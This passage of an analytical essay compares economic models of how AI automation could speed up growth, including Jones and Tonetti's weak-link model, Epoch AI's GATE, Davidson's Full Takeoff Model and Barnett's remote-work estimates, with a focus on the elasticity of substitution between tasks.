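The result does not hold if the automation rate was much lower than estimated. Halving the rate reduces the machine advantage in private business from 3.6 to 0.1 points, and in software, machines would have improved more slowly than people. The baseline would then account for nearly all TFP growth in private business. If the figure for 1950 is right, halving the rate means that machines did 64 percent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81 percent. A language model grading tasks from historical sources could easily be off by that much.

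A lower automation rate would undermine the explanation of past growth but not the forecast of a slow acceleration. If machines have taken over tasks at only half the estimated pace, AI would have to exceed the past pace by even more to speed up growth.

### Unlimited machine work in part of the economy

Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2 percent of US GDP. If AI could do all of today's software work, in any quantity and at no cost, the ceiling formula for inputs that stay in place would give a gain of 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3 and 2 percent at σ = 0.5. The 2 percent share comes from the publishing industries, which include software companies but not the programmers employed by banks and carmakers. With a share of 5 percent, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be only 2.2 percent.

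They apply the same formula to all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this, or about a third of GDP, pays for cognitive work. They calculate that unlimited automation of this work would raise output by 18 percent, though working out the formula exactly gives 19 percent. The result is sensitive to σ. Output would rise by 50 percent at σ = 0.5 and more than triple at σ = 0.75.

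These calculations hold all other inputs fixed, so the people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing afterwards. If they instead all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the number of workers in those tasks would double. With an unchanged capital stock, the gain at σ = 0.3 would then be 48 percent. If the change took ten years, the 18 percent gain would add about 1.7 points to annual growth, and the 48 percent gain would add about 4 points. The larger increase would triple the historical growth rate for that decade, which is still far from explosive growth.

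The calculations also leave out investment and research. A richer economy builds more machines, and cognitive work includes inventing better ones. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat these examples as preliminary to a model in which output, research and automation reinforce one another.

### Two simulations

In the full model, the economy spends part of its output on research. Research adds to a stock of ideas, which makes people slightly better and machines much better at their tasks. As machines improve, firms use them for more tasks, output rises and more money goes into research. This cycle slows as new ideas become harder to find, because research spending must grow three times as fast as the stock of ideas to keep the stock growing at a steady rate. The tasks that people still do also slow the cycle by limiting output.

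Jones and Tonetti simulate three variants. In their baseline, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the other two, machines eventually do every task, or people keep 3 percent of tasks forever.

The first simulation continues the historical pattern of private business, with a machine advantage of 3.6 points a year. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060 income is 13 percent higher than under constant growth. The three variants follow indistinguishable paths for the first 75 years, though they eventually diverge completely.

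Part of this small acceleration may not come from automation. To match the historical data, Jones and Tonetti start the growth of overall productivity, $Z$, at −0.6 percent a year and let this drag fade slowly to zero. Removing it completely would add 0.6 points to annual growth even if machines took over tasks no faster than before, which is more than the whole rise from 2.0 to 2.5 percent.

In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, with an advantage of 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and reaches 9.6 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. Infinite income is impossible, and the result means only that growth in the model keeps rising without limit.

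The simulation starts in 2020, but the US economy did not grow by 4 to 6 percent a year in the years that followed. The simulation's dates are therefore best read as time elapsed since the start of rapid machine improvement, with growth reaching 10 percent after about 20 years and the explosion coming after about 40. Jones and Tonetti regard their two simulations as extremes and expect a mixture of both.

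The second one is less extreme than it sounds, because it copies only the computer industry's machine advantage and leaves out the baseline growth of 9.0 percent a year, which made up most of that industry's progress. But it assumes that machines in care work and construction will improve at a pace that only the makers of computers and electronics have achieved so far.

### When growth feeds on itself

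Whether the cycle of output, research and automation gathers strength or dies down depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi), their measure of increasing returns. In the baseline variant,

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{3}\left(\theta_L + \frac{s_K}{1-s_K}\,\theta_K\right)$$

If output rises by one percent, research spending also rises by one percent. Because ideas become harder to find, the stock of ideas eventually rises by a third of a percent. Each one percent increase in ideas makes people $\theta_L$ = 0.5 percent better at their tasks and machines $\theta_K$ = 4.13 percent better. The improvement in machines has a weight of 0.57, which is capital's long-run income share of 0.36 divided by labour's share of 0.64. Dividing by labour's share accounts for the additional machines that a richer economy can afford. In total, output per person rises by (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13)/3 = 0.95 percent.

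With historical patterns, Φ is 0.95, so each round of the cycle is a little weaker than the last. The economy then approaches a constant growth rate of $\Phi n/(1-\Phi)$, where $n$ is population growth. If $n is 1 percent, that rate is 19 percent a year, but the economy takes far longer than a century to get near it. In the simulation based on computers, $\theta_K$ is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06, so each round is about twice as strong as the last and growth has no upper limit.

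To connect Φ to the data, Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{\hat\psi_L + x/(1-\sigma)}{g_Y}$$

Here $\hat\psi_L$ is the rate at which people improve, 0.5 percent a year, $x$ is the initial automation rate, and $g_Y$ is the initial growth rate of total output, 3 percent. The next table varies σ and holds the other quantities fixed.

| σ | Φ with 1.7% of remaining tasks automated a year (private business) | Φ with 4% a year (computers) |
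|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.83 |
| 0.6 | 1.58 | 3.50 |

At the historical automation rate, Φ crosses one when 1.7/(1 − σ) equals 2.5, which happens at σ = 0.32. That is barely above the value of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti chose, and no available evidence can tell the two apart. The exact formula for Φ gives almost the same answer. In it, capital's long-run income share equals $1/(\mu(1-\sigma))$, where μ describes how steeply the productivity of machines relative to people falls off across the last human tasks. With μ at 3.93, Φ reaches one at a σ of about 0.33. (The paper's list of parameters gives μ as 3.46 and a neighbouring parameter as 3.93, but only 3.93 reproduces the reported values of Φ.)

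It might seem that the whole case for slow growth hangs on two hundredths of σ. But just above one, each round of the cycle is only slightly stronger than the last, so growth takes a very long time to build up. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the time until output becomes infinite:

$$t_\infty = \frac{1}{(\Phi - 1)\,g}$$

where $g$ is the initial growth rate. At σ = 0.35 and initial growth of 2 percent, this takes about 1,300 years. At σ = 0.5 it takes about 170 years, and after the first 50 years growth has risen only to 2.9 percent. The formula ignores population growth, which would bring these dates forward. It also ignores the time that machines need to work through the remaining human tasks, which pushes them back. For the simulation based on computers it gives 23 years, while the full model takes about 40.

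Revisions to Jones and Tonetti's paper show that crossing the threshold makes little difference for decades. The parameters in the January 2026 version put the model above the threshold, and projected income in 2060 was 19 percent above the old trend. In the March version, the model was just below the threshold, and projected income was 13 percent above the trend.

The automation rate matters more than σ here. If machines take over 4 percent of the remaining human tasks a year, Φ exceeds one even when the tasks are perfect complements. At σ = 0.3, Φ reaches one at an automation rate of 1.75 percent, slightly above the measured 1.7 percent. Halving the measured rate reduces Φ to 0.57. A low σ can delay an explosion by decades, but it can't prevent one if machines keep taking over tasks quickly enough and no essential task stays human.

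Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique of Jones and Tonetti's paper, makes a similar point. He expects robots to match a typical human at general physical work by about 2030. After that, the remaining weak links would be things like energy supply rather than human labour, so the elasticity between human and machine tasks would no longer matter. He says that putting these assumptions into the same model should give his own forecast of at least 30 percent growth by 2040. His disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is therefore almost entirely about when machines will take over the remaining tasks.

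### Revisions since March 2026

Jones presented new simulations in May 2026. In the one based on historical patterns, the gain in income rose from 13 to 15 percent. The simulation based on computers, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", changed more. The three growth rates marked on its graph rose from 4.2, 6.1 and 9.6 percent to 4.7, 7.3 and 13.0 percent. Bayesian Investor gives 2040 as the year for the 13.0 percent rate.

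Bayesian Investor also reports that σ had fallen to 0.2. A lower σ on its own would have slowed growth, so the higher growth rates must come from other changes to the model.

The latest version, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), appeared as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on November 23. In *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, Neely (2026) cites two numbers from a recent working paper by Jones and Tonetti. Output rises by less than 1 percent if tasks worth 1 percent of GDP become ten times as productive, but it immediately falls by 68 percent if those tasks become a tenth as productive.

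The CES function yields exactly this loss at σ = 0.2 when inputs stay in place. At σ = 0.3 the loss would be 39 percent. The later work therefore still seems to use the lower value, which strengthens the weak-link argument. At σ = 0.2, unlimited automation of a third of GDP adds 11 percent to output instead of 18 or 19.

The 68 percent loss depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can respond. If workers could move into the failing tasks at once, the loss at σ = 0.2 would be about 6 percent. Jones similarly argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI, but that harm can come quickly because damage to a single link can stop the whole chain.

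### Small estimates that hardly depend on σ

Acemoglu arrived at an even lower forecast without using weak links. *谁想体验一把集体失业？* (梁, 2026), a Chinese essay on the economists' debate, recounts his May 2024 estimate that AI would raise TFP by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years. TFP in the United States normally grows by 1 to 1.5 percent a year. Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem, so σ does not appear in his calculation.

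Including it would have barely changed the estimated gain. AI would produce a gain of about this size if, for example, it cut costs by 13 percent on tasks that make up 5 percent of all costs. If workers could move, output would rise by 0.67 percent at σ = 0.3 and 0.70 percent at σ = 1. If they could not, the gain at σ = 0.3 would still be 0.60 percent.

Aghion and Bunel replied with a higher estimate, 0.7 points a year, which also depends little on σ. If costs fell by a third in tasks that make up a fifth of all costs, the gain over the decade would be of similar size, from 7.5 percent at σ = 0.3 to 8.4 percent at σ = 1.

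Both estimates rest on assumptions about what AI can do, which quickly go out of date. By May 2026 Jones could cite an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, that outperformed every human on a two-hour coding exam from its developer, Anthropic. If AI does whole tasks for a small fraction of a worker's wage, σ becomes important after all. Acemoglu's estimate is best read as a forecast of modest cost savings in a limited set of tasks. It is of little use for predicting what happens in an economy where AI does most cognitive work.

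Other economists who doubt that growth is about to explode still expect considerably more of it than Acemoglu did. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are exploding but consider annual growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, well above the 2.5 percent that the simulation based on historical patterns reaches by 2075.

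Jones himself does not rule out much faster growth. In Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article, he writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year once AI has automated almost all weak links. According to an author's note, he is on leave from Stanford, has been a paid employee of Anthropic since June 30, 2026, and discussed the job only after finishing the article.

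He has since helped write shorter-term forecasts at the company's research institute. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years from 2026 to 2030 and includes both innovation and the movement of displaced workers into other occupations. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year, even though people still do more than half of today's cognitive work.

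## The view that partial automation is enough for very fast growth

Even with weak links, growth can be very fast while people still do much of the work, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues. The ceiling on output rises as machines take over more tasks. Several modellers accept a σ below one but still forecast very fast growth because they expect AI to take over tasks within years instead of generations.

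### From investment to output in GATE

The most detailed model of this kind is GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which Epoch AI released in March 2025. In the model, investment buys computing power, which lets AI take over tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment.

Investors can pay for more chips, better chips or better algorithms. A better algorithm immediately makes every existing chip more useful, while a better chip design improves only chips made afterward. GATE combines all three into a single quantity, effective compute. Adding chips quickly costs disproportionately more because a new chip factory takes about two years to build.

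Part of the effective compute goes into training, which determines how many tasks AI can do. In Epoch AI's default settings, AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start. Above a certain threshold, every tenfold increase in training compute adds about another 15 percent of all tasks, until AI can do everything. Full automation takes about 60 billion times as much effective compute as the largest training run at the start of 2025, although letting AI systems work longer on each problem can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of about 300.

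The rest of the effective compute runs the trained systems as "digital workers", each doing as much of a task as one person would. The hardest tasks need a billion times as much computing power per digital worker as the easiest. Epoch AI puts the computing power available for this at 10²⁸ operations a year at the start of 2025. That would be enough for ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task, but only 10,000 on the hardest.

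Human and digital workers then enter the production function:

$$Y = A\,T^{0.65}K^{0.35},\qquad T=\left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=-0.65$$

$T_i$ is the number of workers of both kinds on task $i$, $T$ is the task total, and $K$ is ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. Overall productivity, $A$, stays constant. The value of ρ corresponds to σ = 0.61, and Epoch AI derived it from estimates of the capital-labour elasticity. (That 0.65 appears twice is a coincidence.)

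In GATE, the CES function covers only the tasks that make up labour. The elasticity of substitution between the task total, $T$, and capital is one, so doubling $T$ raises output by 57 percent even if capital stays fixed. The model therefore has weak links among tasks but not between tasks and capital.

In the model, a single imaginary planner chooses how much to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and ordinary capital, with the aim of maximising a typical household's lifetime well-being. By default, the planner knows from the start that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

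### Growth at different automated shares

At the launch, Epoch AI reported growth of 2 to 20 times the historical average of about 3 percent a year while automation is under way. In June, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, growth of world output can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do just 30 percent of tasks. Growth passes 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They had expected explosive growth at full automation but were surprised by such large effects so far short of it.

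They then switched on three add-ons that dampen growth. The first makes the planner treat each dollar of AI research as if it were ten cents, because AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research. The second makes investors uncertain about whether automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks or continue until every task is automated, with even odds of each. The third ties workers to their original tasks, so those displaced by AI can't move to the remaining human work.

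With all three add-ons, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho compare this to the peak growth rates of East Asian economies in the 20th century. Growth becomes explosive only around full automation.

In these results, 20 percent is GATE's annual growth rate as the economy passes 30 percent automation on its way to full automation, and it depends on how fast AI is taking over tasks at that point. An economy that stayed at 30 percent automation could not sustain that rate. With GATE's elasticity, unlimited AI work in 30 percent of tasks raises the task total to at most 2.5 times what people could do alone, even if every displaced worker moves to the remaining tasks. Once the capital stock had caught up, output would also be at most 2.5 times as high, and growth of 20 percent a year would use up that gain within five years.

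### How much a lower elasticity would change

Potlogea and Ho write that even much tighter bottlenecks typically do not prevent a large acceleration in the first five years of the simulation, but they give no growth rates for these runs. In its documentation, Epoch AI considers values of ρ from −5 to −0.2 and announces a sensitivity analysis, but does not report results from it. It does not list the elasticity among the parameters that seem to matter most, which are the compute needed for automation and the returns to hardware and software research.

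The growth formulas for partial automation make this view plausible, but only if workers can move from automated tasks to the remaining human ones. The table gives the share of the remaining human tasks that AI would have to take over within a year for output to grow by 20 percent, if AI work is plentiful in every automated task and capital grows as fast as output.

| ρ | σ | Workers move | Workers stay |
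|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 3% | 4% |
| −0.65 (GATE's default) | 0.61 | 7% | 11% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 9% | 17% |
| −2.33 | 0.3 | 12% | 35% |
| −5 | 0.17 | 14% | 60% |

If workers move, lowering the elasticity from GATE's default to the bottom of its range only doubles the required pace, because labour reallocation helps at any elasticity. If workers stay where they are, the required pace rises more than fivefold, from 11 to 60 percent.

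The published results never combine the two problems. The run with immobile workers keeps ρ at −0.65, and Potlogea and Ho do not say that workers were immobile in the runs with a lower ρ. Their claim that the Baumol effect is weaker than they had anticipated therefore applies to an economy where displaced workers move to the remaining tasks within a few years. An economy with σ = 0.3 and little retraining would need extremely fast automation to reach the same growth rates.

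Very low elasticities also call for caution because GATE finds the planner's best decisions by numerical search, which becomes unreliable for some parameter values, including a ρ far below zero.

### Objections to GATE

The default simulation has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this "far too aggressive to be plausible", and the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, were astonished by it. The simulation is also unrealistic from the start, because the planner invests 25 trillion dollars in AI in 2025. Even with the add-ons for research and uncertainty, AI investment starts at about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho do not know the main reason for the gap between simulated and actual investment. One explanation they suggest is that real investors may see a flaw in the model.

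Epoch AI replies that GATE's outputs are conditional on its assumptions and are not forecasts, and recommends using the model to study the general pattern of automation. That is reasonable, but growth at 30 percent automation is a quantitative result, and it depends on the pace of automation that the planner's investment pays for. If actual investment is a small fraction of the planner's, AI will take longer to go from automating 10 percent of tasks to 30 percent, and growth during that period will be lower.

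*On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that GATE ignores regulatory, legal and social frictions, and that these matter most for predicting a world without a runaway acceleration. Potlogea and Ho agree that the model leaves out the slow spread of technology through the economy, the robots needed for manual work, and companies with market power. But they note that other critics find it too cautious. GATE holds overall productivity constant, so AI does not speed up research outside its own field. The model also cannot represent an explosion in AI software that leaves the rest of the economy behind.

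Critics object from both sides, but the errors they point to do not necessarily cancel. The frictions matter most in the early years, when AI can do only some tasks and companies are still reorganising around it. Faster research matters most later, because new ideas take time to turn into output. Correcting both would probably make growth slower at 30 percent automation and faster near the end.

In a review published by Epoch AI, an outside economist recommends the GATE paper for a leading journal but considers the fixed value of ρ a significant limitation. People and AI complement each other differently as AI improves. An AI system that does routine work makes an experienced professional more valuable, but a later system may supervise or replace that professional. The reviewer thinks many of the qualitative predictions could be fragile if ρ changes over time or differs widely across the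 economy. GATE's developers accept that a single constant is a simplification.

Differences across the economy, which an average elasticity hides, seem the more serious of the two problems. Suppose only people can do one tenth of tasks, and those tasks are needed in fixed proportion to all the others. Output can then rise at most tenfold, and only after every worker has moved into those tasks. With GATE's uniform elasticity, automating the other nine tenths could multiply the task total by about 345.

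The reviewer also questions whether investment accumulates labour, since a digital worker is a program that can be switched on and off, and investment actually accumulates algorithms and chips. The developers defend the term as a simplification, and the wording does not affect the growth rates. A more important omission is that the model does not give people new tasks as AI takes over old ones. The reviewer's example of a new task is taking part in medical trials for drugs that AI has developed.

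Finally, GATE has only one consumer good, which all tasks together produce. Households in the model cannot spend a growing share of their income on things AI does not make cheaper, so the model leaves out part of the Baumol effect.

Potlogea and Ho therefore reject near-certainty about whether annual growth above 30 percent is possible by 2100, such as a probability below 1 percent or above 99 percent. They find it especially hard to understand why some economists confidently rule out such growth, since a standard economic model so often produces it.

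### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

GATE's link between computing power and automation comes from Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model consists of three CES functions, one each for producing goods and services, research on AI hardware, and research on AI software. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, and AI takes over tasks in all three functions.

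The model mainly estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them. In the 2023 simulations, whose results are now outdated, the median for this transition was 3.6 years and the median date for AI that can do all cognitive work was 2045.

*Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023) weights each task by the wages people earned doing it in 2020. AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations could profitably use it for that task within a year of making this a priority. In the model, organisations start using AI for the task as soon as there is enough computing power.

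In this model, better software makes the next AI system more capable, so AI can do more research tasks, and lets the same chips run more copies of it. Both effects increase the research that goes into the next round of software. Better chips set off the same two feedback loops, but more slowly, because somebody has to manufacture them first.

Partial automation is enough for these loops to matter. If effective compute doubles every year and AI does a quarter of software research, AI adds about 25 percent a year to research inputs, as much as Davidson expects companies to add by hiring. Because of bottlenecks, he guesses that AI would need to do more, perhaps 35 percent of tasks, to match hiring. In his central scenario, going from 20 to 100 percent automation takes 5 years with these loops and 14 years without them.

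Unlike GATE, the Full Takeoff Model has a bottleneck between cognitive labour and physical capital. If capital and technology stay fixed, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold, because it can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. The ceiling formula for inputs that stay in place gives the same factor when cognitive labour and capital each earn half of all income and σ is 0.67.

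### A growth explosion that ends

In both models AI eventually does every task. One objection is that some tasks will always stay human and will hold back the rest. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, an essay based on Davidson's model, accepts that some tasks will stay human, because laws protect some jobs and customers prefer a person in others. It also accepts that the slowest task determines growth in the long run, but argues that output can grow explosively for a while before then.

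To test this, the author capped the share of tasks that AI can ever do and left the rest of Davidson's model unchanged. AI takes over tasks as before until it reaches the cap, and then automation stops.

| Highest possible automated share | Growth first reaches 10% a year in | It stays there for | Peak growth of world output (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | never | – | 6 |
| 40% | 2044 | 5 years | 12 |
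| 60% | 2038 | 10 years | 23 |
| 80% | 2038 | 14 years | 44 |
| 90% | 2038 | 34 years | 60 |
| 95% | 2037 | 47 years | 71 |
| 99% | 2037 | 63 years | 81 |
| 100% | 2037 | ever | 85 |

The claim that double-digit growth can last for decades holds only if AI can do at least 90 percent of tasks. With a limit of 80 percent, such growth lasts 14 years, and with a limit of 60 percent, it lasts 10. Growth exceeds 30 percent only if the limit is above a threshold somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. But even a limit of 40 percent gives five years of growth above 10 percent. That would be unprecedented for the world economy, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that weak links allow only a barely visible acceleration.

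In a second experiment, AI can eventually do every task, but some tasks form a "long tail" that needs far more computing power. If 30 percent of tasks are in the tail and the last of them needs a million times as much compute as AI would otherwise require, growth peaks at 35 percent a year, and full automation comes 12 years after growth reaches double digits. If half of all tasks are in the tail and the factor is a billion, growth peaks at 37 percent a year and full automation takes 41 years.

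Growth stays in double digits throughout those 41 years, but for only 10 years if automation stops permanently at 60 percent. Slow progress on the remaining tasks is therefore enough to keep growth high in this model, though a complete halt ends high growth unless AI already does nearly everything.

The two experiments start from slightly different models. Without any limit or tail, growth peaks at 85 percent in the first and 109 percent in the second, presumably because the author also changed how automation rises from today's level. That adjustment changes peak growth about as much as lowering the limit from 100 to 90 percent does, so the peaks are only rough guides.

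### What keeps growth high for decades

If AI can automate at most 90 percent of tasks, it probably reaches that limit within about five years of 2038, judging by how quickly the unmodified model reaches full automation. Yet growth stays above 10 percent until 2072. For most of that time, AI takes over no new tasks, so something other than further automation must be driving growth.

In Davidson's description of his model, cheap cognitive work at first makes existing factories and equipment much more productive. If output quadruples over three years, it grows by 59 percent a year, about as fast as the peak in the table. After that, capital is the scarce input, and output grows only as fast as people and machines can build more capital.

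A rough calculation with Epoch AI's figures for the world economy gives the speed of this second phase. Capital is worth about 450 trillion dollars, annual output is 110 trillion, and the world saves 27 percent of its output. Annual investment is then 6.6 percent of the capital stock, which barely covers depreciation of 6.5 percent. If output quadruples while the capital stock stays the same, investment rises to 26 percent of the capital stock, and capital grows by about 20 percent a year. Output grows with it until the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck.

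How long that takes depends on the limit to automation. If σ is also 0.67 among cognitive tasks and workers can move between them, automating 90 percent of these tasks raises the ceiling on cognitive work a thousandfold. Capital growing by 20 percent a year takes 38 years to increase by the same factor. With limits of 80 and 95 percent, it takes 26 and 49 years. The simulations give 14, 34 and 47 years for limits of 80, 90 and 95 percent, so this simple calculation seems roughly right, except that it overstates the duration at 80 percent.

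The decades of fast growth therefore depend on the elasticity between cognitive work and capital, which has received much less attention than the elasticity between tasks. The next table shows the same calculation for other values.

| σ between cognitive work and capital | Output with unlimited cognitive work and today's capital | Growth of capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times as high | 2% a year |
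| 0.5 | 2 times | 7% a year |
| 0.6 | 2.8 times | 12% a year |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 20% a year |

At σ = 0.3, growth in the second phase hardly differs from ordinary growth. Double-digit growth requires a σ of about 0.57 or more, if people keep saving the same share of income and technology does not improve.

Neither condition is likely to hold. With unlimited cognitive work, capital would earn nearly all income, and its gross return would rise from about 12 to 33 percent a year even at σ = 0.3. This would give investors a strong reason to save more, and if the world doubled the share of output it saves, capital would grow by 11 percent a year. Technology would also improve. Davidson thinks his model makes this phase unrealistically slow, because general productivity in it does not respond to AI. He expects that billions of AI systems would fairly soon design robot factories that could double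 their own number within a year.

A shortage of manual workers, such as the electricians needed to build factories, could slow growth, but neither Davidson's model nor GATE includes this limit. Davidson's model has no physical labour. It assigns half of output to cognitive work and half to capital, and he notes that a better model would let robots take over physical work in a separate process. GATE assumes that software alone can eventually do every task, including manual ones.

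Suppose instead that physical work that only people can do accounts for a fifth of income, and that no one else can move into it. Even with unlimited amounts of everything else, output could then rise at most 25-fold if σ is 0.67, and twofold if σ is 0.3. At 20 percent growth a year, output would reach these limits after 18 and 4 years. In the first case, a temporary explosion is still possible, but it would be much shorter than in most of the essay's scenarios with high limits. In the second, an explosion would require robots to arrive at almost the same time as cheap cognitive work.

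The essay also uses Davidson's assumption that organisations adopt AI as soon as it can do a task, even though its author stresses that growth depends on deployment rather than capabilities. If adoption were delayed by the same amount for every task, growth would come later but be just as fast. If adoption were spread over a longer period, however, peak growth would be lower. A fourfold rise in output over 20 years is growth of 7 percent a year.

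### Erdil and Besiroglu on bottlenecks

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), a review of the arguments by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives three reasons to expect much faster growth. The first is increasing returns to scale. Doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output, and doubling the number of researchers as well improves technology, so output more than doubles. Today the process stops there because a richer world does not have more people as a result, but it could buy more AI workers. The second reason is that the AI workforce could expand very quickly. Potlogea and Ho add that this alone might be enough for explosive growth, even without increasing returns.

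Both of these reasons are strongest when AI can do nearly everything. The third applies to partial automation, since even a limited gain means very fast growth if it arrives quickly. At σ = 0.3, automating 90 percent of tasks produces a 27-fold gain if workers can move between tasks. That means average growth of more than 30 percent a year if the gain takes 12 years, and 12 percent if it takes 30. If workers stay where they are, the gain is much smaller, and growth averages 9 percent a year over 12 years or 3 percent over 30.

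Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine arguments against explosive growth, including production bottlenecks, and judge most of them unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible once AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is not justified. They leave open questions including the pace of automation and physical bottlenecks in production.

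## The view that tasks substitute easily, and the problem of aggregation

Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 18 percent. In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett considers almost the same scenario, in which AI takes over everything that people can do from home with a computer and an internet connection. He thinks the US economy would probably grow tenfold. Both put the affected work at about a third of the economy. Most of the gap between their results comes from the elasticity, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3 and Barnett believes is far above one.

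### Remote and in-person tasks

Barnett started from O*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks. He had the language model GPT-4o label each task as remote or not, and checked a small random sample himself. The model labelled 34 percent of tasks as remote, but the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13 percent of occupations.

He combines the two kinds of work in a CES function:

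$$Y = A\left[\alpha R^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)N^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

$R$ is the number of remote workers, $N$ is the number of in-person workers, and α, the weight of remote work, is 0.34. AI then multiplies $R$ by 100 to 1,000, which would require tens of billions of digital workers. Ten billion of them would need about as much computing power as 250 million Nvidia H100 chips provide, an amount Barnett thinks could exist in the early 2030s.

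He also assumes that half of the displaced remote workers switch to in-person work. Most jobs mix remote and in-person tasks, so some of this switching could happen without anyone changing jobs. For example, a teacher who no longer writes lesson plans can spend that time in the classroom.

### Evidence from the pandemic and from wages

Barnett infers the elasticity mainly from the COVID-19 pandemic. In the spring of 2020, roughly a third of US workers switched to working from home, yet GDP fell by only about 9 percent, and part of that fall came from people who stopped working. He argues that output should have fallen much further if in-person work were hard to replace.

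For example, if 10 of every 100 equally paid workers are remote at first and 30 more go remote, output in the CES function falls by 27 percent at σ = 0.5, by 9 percent at σ = 3 and by 2 percent at σ = 12.9. Barnett obtained 12.9 by fitting the function to US data since 2008. He advises readers to take the exact number "with a huge grain of salt" but thinks the data are consistent with a value well above 1.

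But an office worker who starts working from home usually keeps doing the same tasks. This appears in the data as a shift from in-person to remote work, even though no remote task has replaced an in-person one. Barnett acknowledges that much of the work people did in offices may have been suitable for home all along. He replies that his conclusion would still hold, because AI could then take over more of the economy. The effect would still be large, but much smaller. At σ = 0.5, with half the displaced workers moving, output could rise at most threefold if 50 percent of tasks were remote, and a tenfold rise would require 75 percent.

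A published reply to Barnett adds that the tasks that moved online were those best suited to remote work, and that government spending supported output during the pandemic. Both make σ look higher than it is. The pandemic also provides no evidence about the effects of a real shortage of essential in-person work, since hospitals, farms and warehouses kept operating.

Barnett's other evidence is the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers, which he uses as a stand-in because jobs that require a degree can often be done remotely. He cites a review of 682 estimates that points to a value of about 4. This matches *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024), which finds a mean of 4 and a lower bound of 2 after correcting for journals' preference for certain results. But an earlier working paper by the same economists, *Skilled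 and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, corrected a similar set of estimates and put the US value at only 0.6 to 0.9. Because the estimate can be above or below 1 depending on the method of correction, it is weak support for a σ of 10.

When graduates become plentiful, firms give them tasks that other workers used to do, so the elasticity between graduates and other workers includes this reassignment. Like the capital-labour elasticity, it is likely to exceed the elasticity between the tasks themselves. The stand-in is also imperfect because many skilled workers, such as surgeons, have to be present in person.

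Barnett's pessimistic case uses σ = 0.5, a value economists have used for food and other goods. According to the reply, however, this number was a rough assumption for developing countries, where many people live close to subsistence, and estimates for the materials firms buy from each other are much closer to zero. At σ = 0.1, even unlimited remote work would raise output by only about 32 percent, nearly all of it from workers who move.

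### Output without a ceiling

The next table applies Barnett's function at several elasticities, with half of the displaced workers moving to in-person work.

| σ | Output, remote work × 100 | Output, remote work × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 1.90 | 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 12 | none |
| 2 | 17 | 132 | none |
| 4 | 26 | 241 | none |
| 10 | 31 | 303 | none |

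Barnett's two scenarios are the rows for 0.5 and 10. He describes the pessimistic result as a doubling of GDP, which is growth of about 7 percent a year if it takes a decade. A tenfold increase in a decade is more than 25 percent a year. He calls even the optimistic scenario conservative in one respect, because the function leaves out the new technology that a larger research workforce would produce.

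If σ is below one, in-person work limits how high output can go, as checking did in the law firm. If σ is above one, output eventually rises in proportion to the number of digital workers, and whether σ is 4 or 10 matters little compared with whether it is above or below one. Barnett can therefore be very unsure of his estimate and still be confident of an enormous gain, provided σ is above one.

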